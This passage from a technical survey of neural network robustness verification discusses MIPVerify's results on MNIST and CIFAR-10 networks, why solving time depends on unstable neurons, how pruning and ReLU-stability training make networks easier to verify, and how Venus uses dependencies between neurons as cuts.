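Adversarial training attacks each training image and trains on the loss for the attacked image. That loss is a lower bound on the worst case, since a better attack might have raised it further. The other two methods use an upper bound. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, start from the LP relaxation. Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem whose valid solutions each bound the original optimum. Wong and Kolter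 can therefore compute a bound with little more than a pass through a modified network, without solving the linear program. The third method takes a similar approach with a semidefinite program, a different convex relaxation whose unknowns form a matrix.

CNN_B and RES come from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018), which made the dual-LP method fast enough for larger networks. It used random projections to make the computation needed for training grow linearly, rather than quadratically, with the number of hidden neurons.

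### The results

In the table, "dual LP" means training with the linear bound, and "dual SDP" means training with the semidefinite bound. The lower and upper bounds are on adversarial error.

| Data | Network and training | ε | Test error | Lower bound | Upper bound | Mean time (s) | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CNN_B, dual LP | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.73% | 2.74% | 46.3 | 1 |
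| MNIST | CNN_A, dual LP | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.5 | **0 (exact)** |
| MNIST | CNN_A, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.21% | 7.21% | 135.7 | 300 |
| MNIST | MLP_B, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 3.7 | **0 (exact)** |
| MNIST | MLP_A, dual SDP | 0.1 | 4.18% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 312.4 | 1,645 |
| MNIST | CNN_A, dual LP | 0.2 | 4.23% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 7.3 | **0 (exact)** |
| MNIST | CNN_B, dual LP | 0.3 | 11.16% | 24.12% | 24.19% | 98.8 | 7 |
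| MNIST | CNN_A, dual LP | 0.3 | 11.40% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 5.1 | **0 (exact)** |
| MNIST | CNN_A, dual LP | 0.4 | 26.13% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 5.1 | **0 (exact)** |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN_A, dual LP | 2/255 | 39.14% | 49.84% | 50.20% | 22.4 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 | RES, dual LP | 8/255 | 72.93% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 15.2 | 31 |

Four of the five exact results are for CNN_A with dual-LP training. Each is for a separate network trained for that radius, so together they do not show how a single network's error grows with ε. Training for larger radii also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The network for ε = 0.4 misclassifies more than a quarter of the unperturbed test images. At that radius a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, which leaves little contrast between the digit and its background.

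For CNN_B, the upper and lower bounds on adversarial error differ by one image at ε = 0.1 and by seven at ε = 0.3. For most purposes these results are as good as exact, since each image changes the error by only 0.01 percentage points. MIPVerify's real failures are on the adversarially trained CNN_A and the 500-neuron network. The adversarial error of this CNN_A could be anywhere from 4.21% to 7.21%, so the results don't show whether it is more or less robust than the dual-LP version, at 4.38%. For the 500-neuron network, the upper bound is more than twice the lower bound.

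An earlier version of the paper gives a different exact value for the adversarially trained MLP_B, 9.68%. The two figures differ by six images, so at least one is wrong unless the network or the query changed between versions. Any such figure is also exact only if the solver's arithmetic is correct. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes specially built networks for which MIPVerify wrongly reports a robust accuracy of 97% because of floating-point effects.

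CIFAR-10 stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 allows a change of two steps and 8/255 a change of eight. These are small next to the MNIST radii, where 0.1 is about 25 steps. Even so, both CIFAR-10 networks are poor classifiers. RES labels only 2,707 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Of these, MIPVerify proved 2,240 robust, found counterexamples for 436 and timed out on 31. The timeouts are 1.1% of the correctly labelled images and 0.31% of the whole test set.

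Misclassified images also lower the mean times, because they need no search. RES appears faster to verify than CNN_A on CIFAR-10, averaging 15 seconds per image against 22, although it has 17 times as many ReLUs. If misclassified images took no time, the averages over the remaining images would be about 56 seconds for RES and 37 for CNN_A.

### Why size does not predict solving time

The network that caused the most timeouts has 500 neurons, while one with 48,064 neurons left only one image undecided. Tjeng and colleagues counted several quantities that might explain this. The table gives averages per image for the five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, ordered by solving time.

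| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels eliminated | Search nodes | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN_A, dual LP | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 2 | 3.5 |
| MLP_B, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 87 | 3.7 |
| CNN_B, dual LP | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 8 | 46.3 |
| CNN_A, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 750 | 135.7 |
| MLP_A, dual SDP | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 4,600 | 312.4 |

The two versions of CNN_A make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their weights. The adversarially trained version has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons as the other and half as many eliminated labels, and its mean verification time is 39 times as long. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that verification time depends on how many neurons are unstable and how many labels remain, rather than on the total number of neurons.

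The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain how much work the solver had to do. CNN_B has slightly more of them than MLP_A (312 against 298), yet the solver needed about 8 nodes per image on CNN_B and 4,600 on MLP_A. Label elimination explains this difference better. On MLP_A, MIPVerify could rule out almost no labels, so the solver had to consider all nine rivals for almost every image.

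Both numbers probably reflect how tight the LP relaxation is on a given network. Dual-LP training lowers a bound derived from this relaxation, so the solver often needs no branching on the resulting networks. On CNN_A at ε = 0.1, it needed none for over 95% of the images. The solver can leave an unstable neuron unsplit if the slack in that neuron's triangle relaxation doesn't matter to the final scores.

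Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, provide direct evidence for this. They tried to prove robustness with the LP relaxation alone, on 1,000 random test images at ε = 0.1. On the 500-neuron network, the relaxation failed for 97% of the images. On another network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, which had gone through dual-LP training, it failed for only 22%. They also report that a typical image leaves 75% of the hidden neurons able to switch on or off in the first network and 20% in the second. (The 298 unstable neurons in the table are only 60%, a difference that must come from the images or from MIPVerify's limits on pixel values.)

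Total solve time also depends on the time per node. MLP_B requires more than forty times as many nodes as the dual-LP version of CNN_A but takes about the same total time, because linear programs for 400 neurons are small. CNN_B requires few nodes but still takes 46 seconds, presumably mostly spent computing bounds for its many neurons and solving a very large relaxation.

All these figures also depend on the radius ε. Tjeng and colleagues varied ε for the CNN_A trained with dual LP at ε = 0.1 and found that the number of unstable neurons rises sharply just above 0.102. The 3.5 seconds per image is therefore a poor guide to how long the same network would take at 0.12, for example. The number of unstable neurons rose much less abruptly for the adversarially trained MLP_B and for the 500-neuron network.

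*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) reported the opposite pattern, with MIPVerify taking longer to verify robust networks than ordinary ones. The paper used MIPVerify to find the smallest l1 change that fools the network, and such a search starts without a radius that would make neurons stable. A robust network's nearest counterexample is also farther away, so the solver has to exclude a larger region, which may be why verification took longer. On two shallow, fully connected networks, MIPVerify finished more than 90% of 100 images within 240 seconds. Convolutional layers and greater depth slowed it so much that the researchers used another method for their remaining experiments.

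### A tighter relaxation for the 500-neuron network

If the LP relaxation is the obstacle on MLP_A, a tighter relaxation should help, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it does. They start from another exact description of a ReLU with pre-activation x and output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y·(y − x) = 0.

The last condition forces y to be either 0 or x. It contains products of variables, so a linear program cannot express it. Raghunathan and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and arrange these variables in a matrix. The matrix would have rank one if each new variable equaled the product it replaces. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a weaker condition that solvers can handle efficiently.

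The matrix also contains products of different neurons' outputs, so the relaxation limits combinations of neurons, whereas the triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately. One of their examples has two inputs between −ε and ε and two hidden neurons with the pre-activations x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The sum of the two outputs never exceeds 2ε. Each pre-activation ranges from −2ε to 2ε, so the triangles allow outputs of up to

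(x1 + x2 + 2ε)/2 and (x1 − x2 + 2ε)/2.

Their sum is x1 + 2ε, which reaches 3ε. Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general bound, which implies that the semidefinite relaxation allows at most about 2.83ε here. Its advantage grows with the size of the network. For random weights of ±1, with m hidden neurons and d inputs, the LP bound grows in proportion to m·d and the semidefinite bound in proportion to m√d + d√m.

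On the 500-neuron network, the incomplete method of Raghunathan and colleagues proved robustness for all but 20% of the 1,000 images. MIPVerify, a complete method run with a 20-minute limit per image, did so for all but 30.81% of the full test set, a difference too large to be due to the sample. Their method was slower, averaging 25 minutes per image on a four-core machine, compared with about five for MIPVerify. They could not run it on convolutional networks, because the matrix becomes too large for standard solvers.

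Tjeng and colleagues note that an older semidefinite bound, which was used to train this network, proves robustness for 372 of the images on which MIPVerify timed out. Adding these proofs to MIPVerify's would reduce the number of undecided images to 1,273 and the upper bound to 27.09%. Modifying the network by setting most of its small weights to zero also greatly reduced the number of timeouts.

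### Counterexamples that a gradient attack missed

Most robustness papers measure robustness by attacking the network, so Tjeng and colleagues compared their counterexamples with those found by a widely used attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the allowed box around an image and repeatedly takes a step that increases the loss, moving back into the box whenever a step leaves it. MIPVerify found a counterexample for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for some on which PGD failed.

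The exact results for CNN_A with dual-LP training let us count the images for which PGD missed an adversarial example. The second column of the table contains only images that the network classifies correctly in their original form but misclassifies after a perturbation.

| ε | Images with a counterexample | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 645 | 114 | 18% |
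| 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, someone relying on this attack would have put the adversarial error at 39.22% instead of 48.98%.

Like Sherlock's climbs, PGD can end at a local maximum, so it succeeds only if it starts in a region from which the climb leads to a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues expected that region to be small when even the nearest counterexample lies almost at the edge of the box, because little of the box can then be adversarial. To test this, they grouped the vulnerable images by distance to the nearest counterexample, in bins 0.01 wide, and ran PGD once on each image from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest counterexample was close to the original image, but its success rate fell steeply as the distance approached ε.

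The MIPVerify paper points out that a network whose counterexamples mostly lie just inside the perturbation radius would look robust under PGD without being robust, and that a designer could deliberately train a network this way.

The attack is weak with a single random start, and more starts would have found some of the missing counterexamples, but they are not always enough. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) introduces a gradient-free attack that lowered the estimate of robust accuracy on one adversarially trained MNIST network by over 22 percentage points compared with PGD.

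An incomplete verifier can overestimate adversarial error, just as an attack can underestimate it, and a complete verifier is useful for the images between the two estimates. For CNN_A at ε = 0.1, PGD gives a lower bound of 4.11% on adversarial error, and Wong and Kolter's method gives an upper bound of 5.82%. That leaves 171 images unresolved. MIPVerify found counterexamples for 27 of them and proved the other 144 robust. At ε = 0.4, the two fast methods leave 2,327 images unresolved, almost a quarter of the test set, and MIPVerify decided all of these too. Tjeng and colleagues recommend running fast attacks and incomplete verifiers first, and using MIPVerify only on the images that remain.

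### Exact distances on two very small networks

Tjeng and colleagues compared MIPVerify with Reluplex on finding the smallest distortion that makes a network assign an image a given wrong label. They took the Reluplex measurements from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), who had tested two MNIST networks without robust training, one with two layers of 20 neurons and one with three. Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on the same weights, images and target labels, restricted it to one thread as Weng and colleagues had done, and removed the time limit.

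On the two-layer network, Reluplex took between 38 seconds and 6 minutes per image on average, depending on how the target label was chosen. On the three-layer network, it took between 4.7 and 12.6 hours. The 20 additional neurons thus multiplied the time by more than a hundred. MIPVerify's speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times reduces those hours to between 17 seconds and 8 minutes.

Weng and colleagues included Reluplex mainly to check their own incomplete method, Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, so it can bound the whole network with matrix multiplications, without a solver. The table gives their average l∞ distances for randomly chosen target labels, with the average time per image in brackets.

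| Method | Two layers of 20 | Three layers of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin, guaranteed lower bound | 0.031 (3 ms) | 0.023 (6 ms) |
| Linear programs for every layer, guaranteed lower bound | 0.032 (1.9 s) | 0.025 (7.2 s) |
| Reluplex, true minimum | 0.078 (38 s) | 0.068 (11.6 h) |
| Attack, upper bound | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The best guaranteed bound is 41% of the true distance for two layers and 36% for three. Tjeng and colleagues note that an incomplete verifier might certify a network only up to ε = 0.05 when it is robust up to 0.1. For l1 distances, they found that MIPVerify took about as long to compute the true minimum as linear programs for every layer took to produce a lower bound, roughly 17 seconds for two layers and 80 seconds for three.

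These ratios apply only to networks without robust training. On the dual-LP networks, the incomplete bounds are much closer to the true values. For CNN_A, the bound is 5.82% and the true value is 4.38%.

The attack in the last row comes closer to the true minimum than any guaranteed bound, overshooting it by 4% for two layers and 19% for three. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, later used MIPVerify's exact distances to test attacks more thoroughly. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the smallest distance found by a pool of seven attacks was on average only 2% to 5% above the exact one. This is compatible with PGD's many misses at a fixed radius, because Marro and Lombardi used seven attacks instead of one and measured the size of the overshoot. At a fixed radius, even a small overshoot counts as a miss if the nearest counterexample lies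 just inside the radius.

### A network with over 100,000 ReLUs

In the abstract of their 2019 paper, Tjeng and colleagues say that the residual network, with more than 100,000 ReLUs, is several orders of magnitude larger than any network a complete verifier had handled before. This is fair for image classifiers, because the largest MNIST network in the earlier work they cite had 200 hidden neurons. But Sherlock had already bounded the output of a network with 6,845 neurons, though only a few inputs, and the residual network is 16 times that size.

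The result shows that MIPVerify can compute bounds for 107,496 neurons, build the program and get an answer from Gurobi within the time limit for all but 31 images. It can also do this for a residual network, which has a more complicated structure than the networks in earlier studies.

On average, only about 1,900 of the neurons, or 1.8%, were unstable, so the result does not show that a solver can search through the on/off patterns of 100,000 neurons. Even 1,900 unstable neurons allow 2¹⁹⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to explore unless the relaxation rules out nearly all of them at once. Sherlock finished its largest network quickly for a similar reason.

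The result also does not carry over to an ordinary network of the same size. Tjeng and colleagues observed that very few neurons are provably stable in networks without robust training, so a program for such a network could contain tens of thousands of 0/1 variables. The program for RES had few of these variables because the network's training kept the bounds tight at exactly the radius of the query, but also left it with a test error of 72.93%.

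Wong and Kolter wrote in 2017 that methods based on integer programming seemed highly unlikely ever to scale to ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger. Verifying a residual network for 32-by-32-pixel images does not contradict that prediction. The 2025 survey *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* still describes using mixed-integer programs directly as a way to verify small networks.

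## Training and pruning networks so that the solver can finish

MIPVerify's timeouts depended more on how a network was trained than on its size, which suggests that developers can get more verdicts by changing the network without changing the solver. The simplest change is to delete small weights after training. A more thorough approach is to add terms to the training loss that favour sparse weights and stable neurons.

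### Deleting small weights

Tjeng and colleagues tried deletion on MLP_A, the 500-neuron MNIST network with semidefinite training, on which MIPVerify had left 1,645 images undecided. Many of its weights were close to zero and probably had little influence on any prediction. They still made the solver's task harder, because each weight adds a term to a constraint, and mixing tiny coefficients with large ones can cause numerical trouble. In each layer, Tjeng and colleagues set a chosen fraction of the weights to zero, smallest first, and scaled up the rest to keep the sum of the absolute values unchanged. (Skipping the scaling made little difference.)

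| Hidden-layer weights deleted | Output-layer weights deleted | Test error | Lower bound | Upper bound | Mean time (s) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 4.18% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 312.4 | 16.45% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.22% | 14.60% | 25.25% | 196.0 | 10.65% |
| 80% | 25% | 4.22% | 15.03% | 18.26% | 69.7 | 3.23% |
| 90% | 25% | 4.93% | 17.97% | 18.76% | 22.2 | 0.79% |

Deleting 80% of the hidden-layer weights raises the test error by only four images in 10,000 and lowers the upper bound on adversarial error from 30.81% to 18.26%. Deleting 90% reduces timeouts by a further 244 images but adds 294 known misclassifications, so there are 50 fewer proofs and the upper bound rises again. Tjeng and colleagues think the true adversarial error probably increased between 80% and 90%, which is plausible but not certain, because the bounds for the two networks overlap between 17.97%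 and 18.26%.

Pruning may not have made the network more robust, even though the upper bound on its error fell. The original network's true error is unknown, and the lower bound rose each time more of the network was pruned.

### Sparse weights from the start

Tjeng and colleagues suggested that building sparsity and stability into the training might work better than cutting weights afterwards. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, tested this with MIPVerify and a limit of 120 seconds per image. They started from adversarial training of CNN_A, the small convolutional network, and added three measures one at a time:

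- **An l1 penalty** adds the sum of the absolute weights, times a small constant, to the loss. This drives many weights towards zero.
- **Small-weight pruning** sets every weight below 0.001 in absolute value to zero.
- **ReLU pruning** removes the on/off choice from neurons that rarely use it. If fewer than 10% of the training images activate a neuron, its output becomes 0 for every input. If fewer than 10% leave it inactive, its output becomes its pre-activation.

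The table gives the results on MNIST at ε = 0.1. "Proved robust" is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly and for which MIPVerify found a proof.

| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable neurons | Solve time (s) | Timeouts | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 | 77% | 19% |
| + l1 penalty | 99.00% | 505 | 22.0 | 13.81% | 82.17% |
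| + small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 503 | 11.7 | 5.80% | 89.13% |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 278 | 6.4 | 2.87% | 91.58% |

With plain adversarial training, so many queries remained unresolved that Xiao and colleagues checked only 100 images for that network, allowing an hour for each. The l1 penalty increases sparsity and also shrinks the weights, which narrows the range of each pre-activation and reduces the number of unstable neurons by two thirds. Pruning small weights hardly changes the number of unstable neurons, so it shows the effect of sparsity almost by itself. It halves the solving time and cuts the time for computing bounds from 79 to 19 seconds.

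### A penalty on neurons whose bounds straddle zero

To reduce the remaining 278 unstable neurons directly, Xiao and colleagues add another term to the loss, which they call RS loss, for ReLU stability. For a neuron whose pre-activation has the bounds l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If the neuron is stable, l and u do not have opposite signs, so their product is at least 0 and the penalty is at most −0.76. If it is unstable, the product is negative and the penalty can rise towards 1. For example, bounds of 0.1 and 2 give −0.83, while bounds of −1 and 2 give 0.76. The penalty replaces a direct count of unstable neurons, which would change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training.

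Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, criticises the formula for ignoring how far a neuron is from being stable. A neuron with bounds of −1 and 1 gets the same penalty as one with bounds of −0.01 and 100, because the product is −1 in both cases, although a shift of 0.01 would stabilise the second. Tsay instead penalises an unstable neuron by the smaller of −l and u, which is 1 for the first neuron and 0.01 for the second. The formula's tanh is also nearly flat for large negative products, so a neuron with bounds of −5 and 6 has almost the highest possible penalty but hardly any gradient to reduce it.

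The bounds change with the weights at every training step, and recomputing them with linear programs would take too long. Xiao and colleagues therefore use interval arithmetic, which needs only matrix multiplications. When a neuron is always on, they refine the method by using the formula for its pre-activation in the next layer, instead of only its range. In their example, an input z between 0 and 1 feeds two hidden neurons with the pre-activations 2 + z and 2 − z. Plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 3 to 5 for the sum of their outputs. Since both neurons are always on, the sum is (2 + z) + (2 − z), which is exactly 4.

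On the small MNIST networks, plain interval arithmetic overestimates the number of unstable neurons in the third layer by up to 128.5%, and the refined version by up to 36.8%. Training therefore penalises some stable neurons as well as all the unstable ones. The refined version needs a lot of memory, so Xiao and colleagues used the plain one for larger networks.

### Results at five radii

For each radius, Xiao and colleagues trained two networks with the l1 penalty and both kinds of pruning, but used RS loss for only one of them. Each cell gives the value without RS loss, then the value with it.

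| Data and ε | Unstable neurons | Solve time (s) | Timeouts | Proved robust | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 / 101 | 6.43 / 0.49 | 2.87% / 0.05% | 91.58% / 94.33% | 98.94% / 98.68% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 / 108 | 9.41 / 1.13 | 4.26% / 0.19% | 86.45% / 89.79% | 98.40% / 98.10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 / 102 | 11.80 / 2.78 | 5.84% / 1.02% | 77.99% / 80.68% | 97.75% / 97.33% |
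| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 / 234 | 21.75 / 13.50 | 4.70% / 1.86% | 45.53% / 45.93% | 64.64% / 61.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 / 54 | 82.91 / 22.33 | 26.37% / 2.47% | 7.09% / 20.27% | 50.69% / 40.45% |

RS loss makes solving 4 to 13 times as fast on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast on CIFAR-10. These speedups exclude the time spent computing the bounds, which is 4 to 10 seconds on MNIST and 39 to 73 seconds on CIFAR-10. When that time is included, the speedup on MNIST at ε = 0.1 falls from a factor of 13 to about 3.

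The extra proofs do not show that RS loss makes a network more robust. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy is between 20.27% and 22.74% with RS loss. Without it, the lower limit from proofs is 7.09% and the upper limit from a PGD attack is 31.28%, so the network trained without RS loss could be the more robust of the two. At the other four radii, the range with RS loss also lies entirely inside the range without it.

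A developer can choose how much accuracy to give up. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a heavier RS loss reduced the number of unstable neurons to 16% of the number without it and made solving 65 times as fast, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained using RS loss with plain interval arithmetic had 46.19% test accuracy, and the solver proved 18.90% of the images robust. This version loses less than half as much accuracy as the refined one and has only slightly fewer proofs.

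RS loss was less reliable on larger networks. On a network with four convolutional layers trained with RS loss, MIPVerify decided all of the first 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, but timed out on 24% of them at ε = 0.3.

Tjeng and colleagues tested dual-LP-trained networks with the same small architecture. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the dual-LP network labels 88.60% of the test images correctly and is robust on 74.21%, both lower than the RS network's results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two networks have almost the same test accuracy, but MIPVerify proved robustness for 49.80% of the images with the dual-LP network, against 45.93% with the RS network. MIPVerify's time limit per image was ten times as long for the dual-LP networks.

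### A proof about a different network

Duong, Xu and colleagues object in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) that such techniques "do not verify the original neural network". This is true of pruning after training. A proof about MLP_A with 90% of its hidden-layer weights deleted does not apply to the original network, and the pruned network makes more mistakes. Pruning therefore does not help an auditor who has to assess a network already in use.

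Their own tool, VeriStable, leaves the network unchanged and, during the search, looks for neurons that become stable after it fixes others. In the two-input example from the first section, the second neuron becomes stable once the search assumes h1 ≤ 0. This technique, together with parallel search and restarts, let VeriStable solve 12 times as many problems as its predecessor, NeuralSAT.

Unlike an auditor, a developer who controls the training can deploy the network that has the proofs. Xiao and colleagues call this co-design, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists their method under "verifiability by design". On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the developer can choose a network that mislabels 0.83% of the test images and has proofs for 19% of those checked, or one that mislabels 1.32% and has proofs for 94.33%. Anyone who needs guarantees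 would probably accept half a percentage point more errors. The case for this trade-off is much weaker on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where RS loss lowers accuracy by ten percentage points and the resulting network mislabels most images even without perturbation.

Xiao and colleagues expect sparse weights and stable neurons to help any exact verifier. They contrast this with training a network for one particular incomplete method, since other incomplete methods may give poor bounds on that network.

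### The price in accuracy since 2018

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, report that RS networks quickly become hard to verify as the radius grows. They trained MNIST networks for ε = 0.3 and checked 1,000 images with α,β-CROWN. On one architecture, the share of images proved robust fell from 96.9% at ε = 0.1 to 3.9% at ε = 0.3. The 3.9% figure is hard to reconcile with the 80.68% that Xiao and colleagues reached at the same radius. The later network had a higher test accuracy, 99.2%, and almost no stable neurons at that radius, so its penalty was probably too weak.

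Liu and colleagues propose a different penalty that needs no bounds. It compares each image with a perturbed copy and discourages neurons from changing state between the two. Adding it to RS training raised the share of images proved robust at ε = 0.3 from 3.9% to 79.0% and lowered test accuracy by 2.8 points. They conclude that combining methods requires a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability.

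The trade-off is steeper on CIFAR-10. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) studies grafting, which replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions that need no 0/1 variable. At a perturbation size of 2/255, a large adversarially trained convolutional network had a test accuracy of 86.76%, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 1.5% of the images. An earlier form of grafting combined with RS loss gave 77.04% and 41.3%. Han and Kim selected neurons differently and used a new stability penalty, which gave 69.39% and 50.6%.

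Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured this trade-off more directly in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They first train a teacher network adversarially, then train a student with the same architecture to reproduce the teacher's answers on attacked images. A second term in the student's loss keeps the student's interval bounds tight. Each pair in the table gives the teacher's value, then the student's.

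| Data and ε | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Student proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% / 99.25% | 98.97% / 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% / 98.85% | 93.83% / 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 79.21% | 72.41% / 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% / 53.69% | 41.99% / 36.69% | 35.84% |

α,β-CROWN could not prove the teachers robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. Compared with its teacher, the student loses little accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on unmodified test images is about 9 points lower at 2/255 and 20 points lower at 8/255, but its accuracy under attack is only 4 to 5 points lower. The student at 8/255 is still far better than the RS network of 2018, which had a test accuracy of 40.45% and was proved robust on 20.27% of the images, although the student is also larger and was checked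 with a faster verifier.

The teacher has already lost some accuracy in becoming robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds that robustness at 8/255 lowers test accuracy by 4.8 to 7.8 points. The networks differ from those of Melis and colleagues, so the two losses can't simply be added, but in these measurements provability at this radius lowers accuracy considerably more than adversarial training does.

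The loss of accuracy can be much smaller outside image classification. Tsay trains small networks to replace complicated functions inside larger optimisation problems, where the solver has to search the network's whole input range. Penalties on wide bounds, unstable neurons and loose relaxations cut solving times by a factor of up to 10,000, and the networks still approximated their functions about as well.

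## Venus: dependencies between neurons as cuts

Venus makes the solver's task easier by looking for unstable neurons that constrain each other. Unlike training a network to have stable neurons, this leaves the network unchanged. If one neuron can only be off when another is on, the solver never needs to examine a branch in which both are off. Botoeva and colleagues call such a relation a dependency. Venus finds dependencies while Gurobi is searching and adds them as cuts, which are extra linear constraints. The cuts rule out some combinations of values for the 0/1 variables without changing the number of variables.

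### What one dependency excludes

Two unstable neurons, j and k, have a dependency if every allowed input that puts j in a particular state, on or off, also puts k in a particular state. For example, if j being off forces k to be on, then they cannot both be off, but the other three combinations are allowed. This also means that k being off forces j to be on.

With n unstable neurons there are 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and j and k are both off in 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Each dependency therefore excludes a quarter of all patterns. Different dependencies exclude some of the same patterns, so two that involve four different neurons leave 9/16 of the patterns, not half.

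The solver's work may shrink by much more or much less than a quarter. No real input produces the excluded patterns, and without the cuts the solver might have discarded many of them together after solving a single linear program, or it might have had to split dozens of neurons to rule them out.

### Neurons in consecutive layers

Suppose the unstable neuron j feeds neuron k in the next layer with weight w, and the output of j lies between 0 and u. In interval arithmetic, a negative w puts the term w·u into the lower bound of k, and a positive w puts it into the upper bound. When j is off, its output is 0 and the term disappears. This gives two tests:

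- If (lower bound of k) − w·u ≥ 0, then j off forces k on.
- If (upper bound of k) − w·u ≤ 0, then j off forces k off.

In the two-input example from the first section, the hidden neurons have the pre-activations h1 = x1 + x2, between −1 and 2, and h2 = x2 − x1, between −2 and 1. A neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation o = r1 − r2, which interval arithmetic places between −1 and 2. The second hidden neuron feeds it with weight −1 and has an output of at most 1. If h2 is off, the lower bound of o rises from −1 to

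−1 − (−1)(1) = 0,

so the neuron of o is on. In the paper by Botoeva and colleagues, the caption of the figure has this neuron off, but the calculation agrees with the one here.

Both tests start from a neuron that is off. If j is on, its output can still be anything from 0 to u, so interval arithmetic gives the same bounds for k as before. Botoeva and colleagues conclude that a neuron that is on never forces a neuron in the next layer on or off. Some networks do have such dependencies, though the tests can't detect them. For example, if two hidden neurons have pre-activations h and −h, a neuron in the next layer that subtracts the second output from the first has pre-activation h, so it is on whenever the first neuron is on.

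The subtraction also requires a bound that includes the whole term w·u, and a tighter bound may not. Consider a neuron with the pre-activation o − 0.2. A linear program gives it a lower bound of about −0.87. Subtracting −1 gives 0.13, which wrongly implies that the neuron must be on whenever h2 is off. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.8, both hidden neurons are off and the pre-activation is −0.2. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.2, and subtracting −1 gives the correct value, −0.2. An implementation can use any valid method to bound the outputs of the previous layer, but it must use interval arithmetic for the last step, from those outputs to k.

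### Neurons in the same layer

Neurons in the same layer do not feed each other, but they share inputs. To compare two of them, with pre-activations hⱼ and hₖ, Venus determines what values one pre-activation can take when the other is exactly 0.

| When hₖ = 0, hⱼ is always | When hⱼ = 0, hₖ is always | Impossible | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | both on | j on forces k off |
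| positive | positive | both off | j off forces k on |
| negative | positive | j on, k off | j on forces k on |
| positive | negative | j off, k on | j off forces k off |

Plotting each allowed input as the point (hⱼ, hₖ) shows why. Both coordinates are linear functions of the same inputs, and the allowed inputs form a box, so the points fill a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Since both neurons are unstable, the region crosses both axes.

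Under the conditions in the first row of the table, no input can turn both neurons on. If one did, hⱼ and hₖ would both be positive at its point. On a line from there to a point where hₖ = 0 and hⱼ is therefore negative, hⱼ would reach 0 while hₖ was still positive. This contradicts the condition that hₖ is negative whenever hⱼ = 0. The other three rows follow in the same way after reversing the sign of one or both pre-activations.

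If x1 ranges only from 0.2 to 1 in the two-input example, the neurons are still unstable, because h1 lies between −0.8 and 2 and h2 between −2 and 0.8.

- If h1 = 0, then x2 = −x1, so h2 = −2·x1, which lies between −2 and −0.4.
- If h2 = 0, then x2 = x1, so h1 = 2·x1, which lies between 0.4 and 2.

With h1 as hⱼ and h2 as hₖ, this is the last row of the table, so h1 off forces h2 off.

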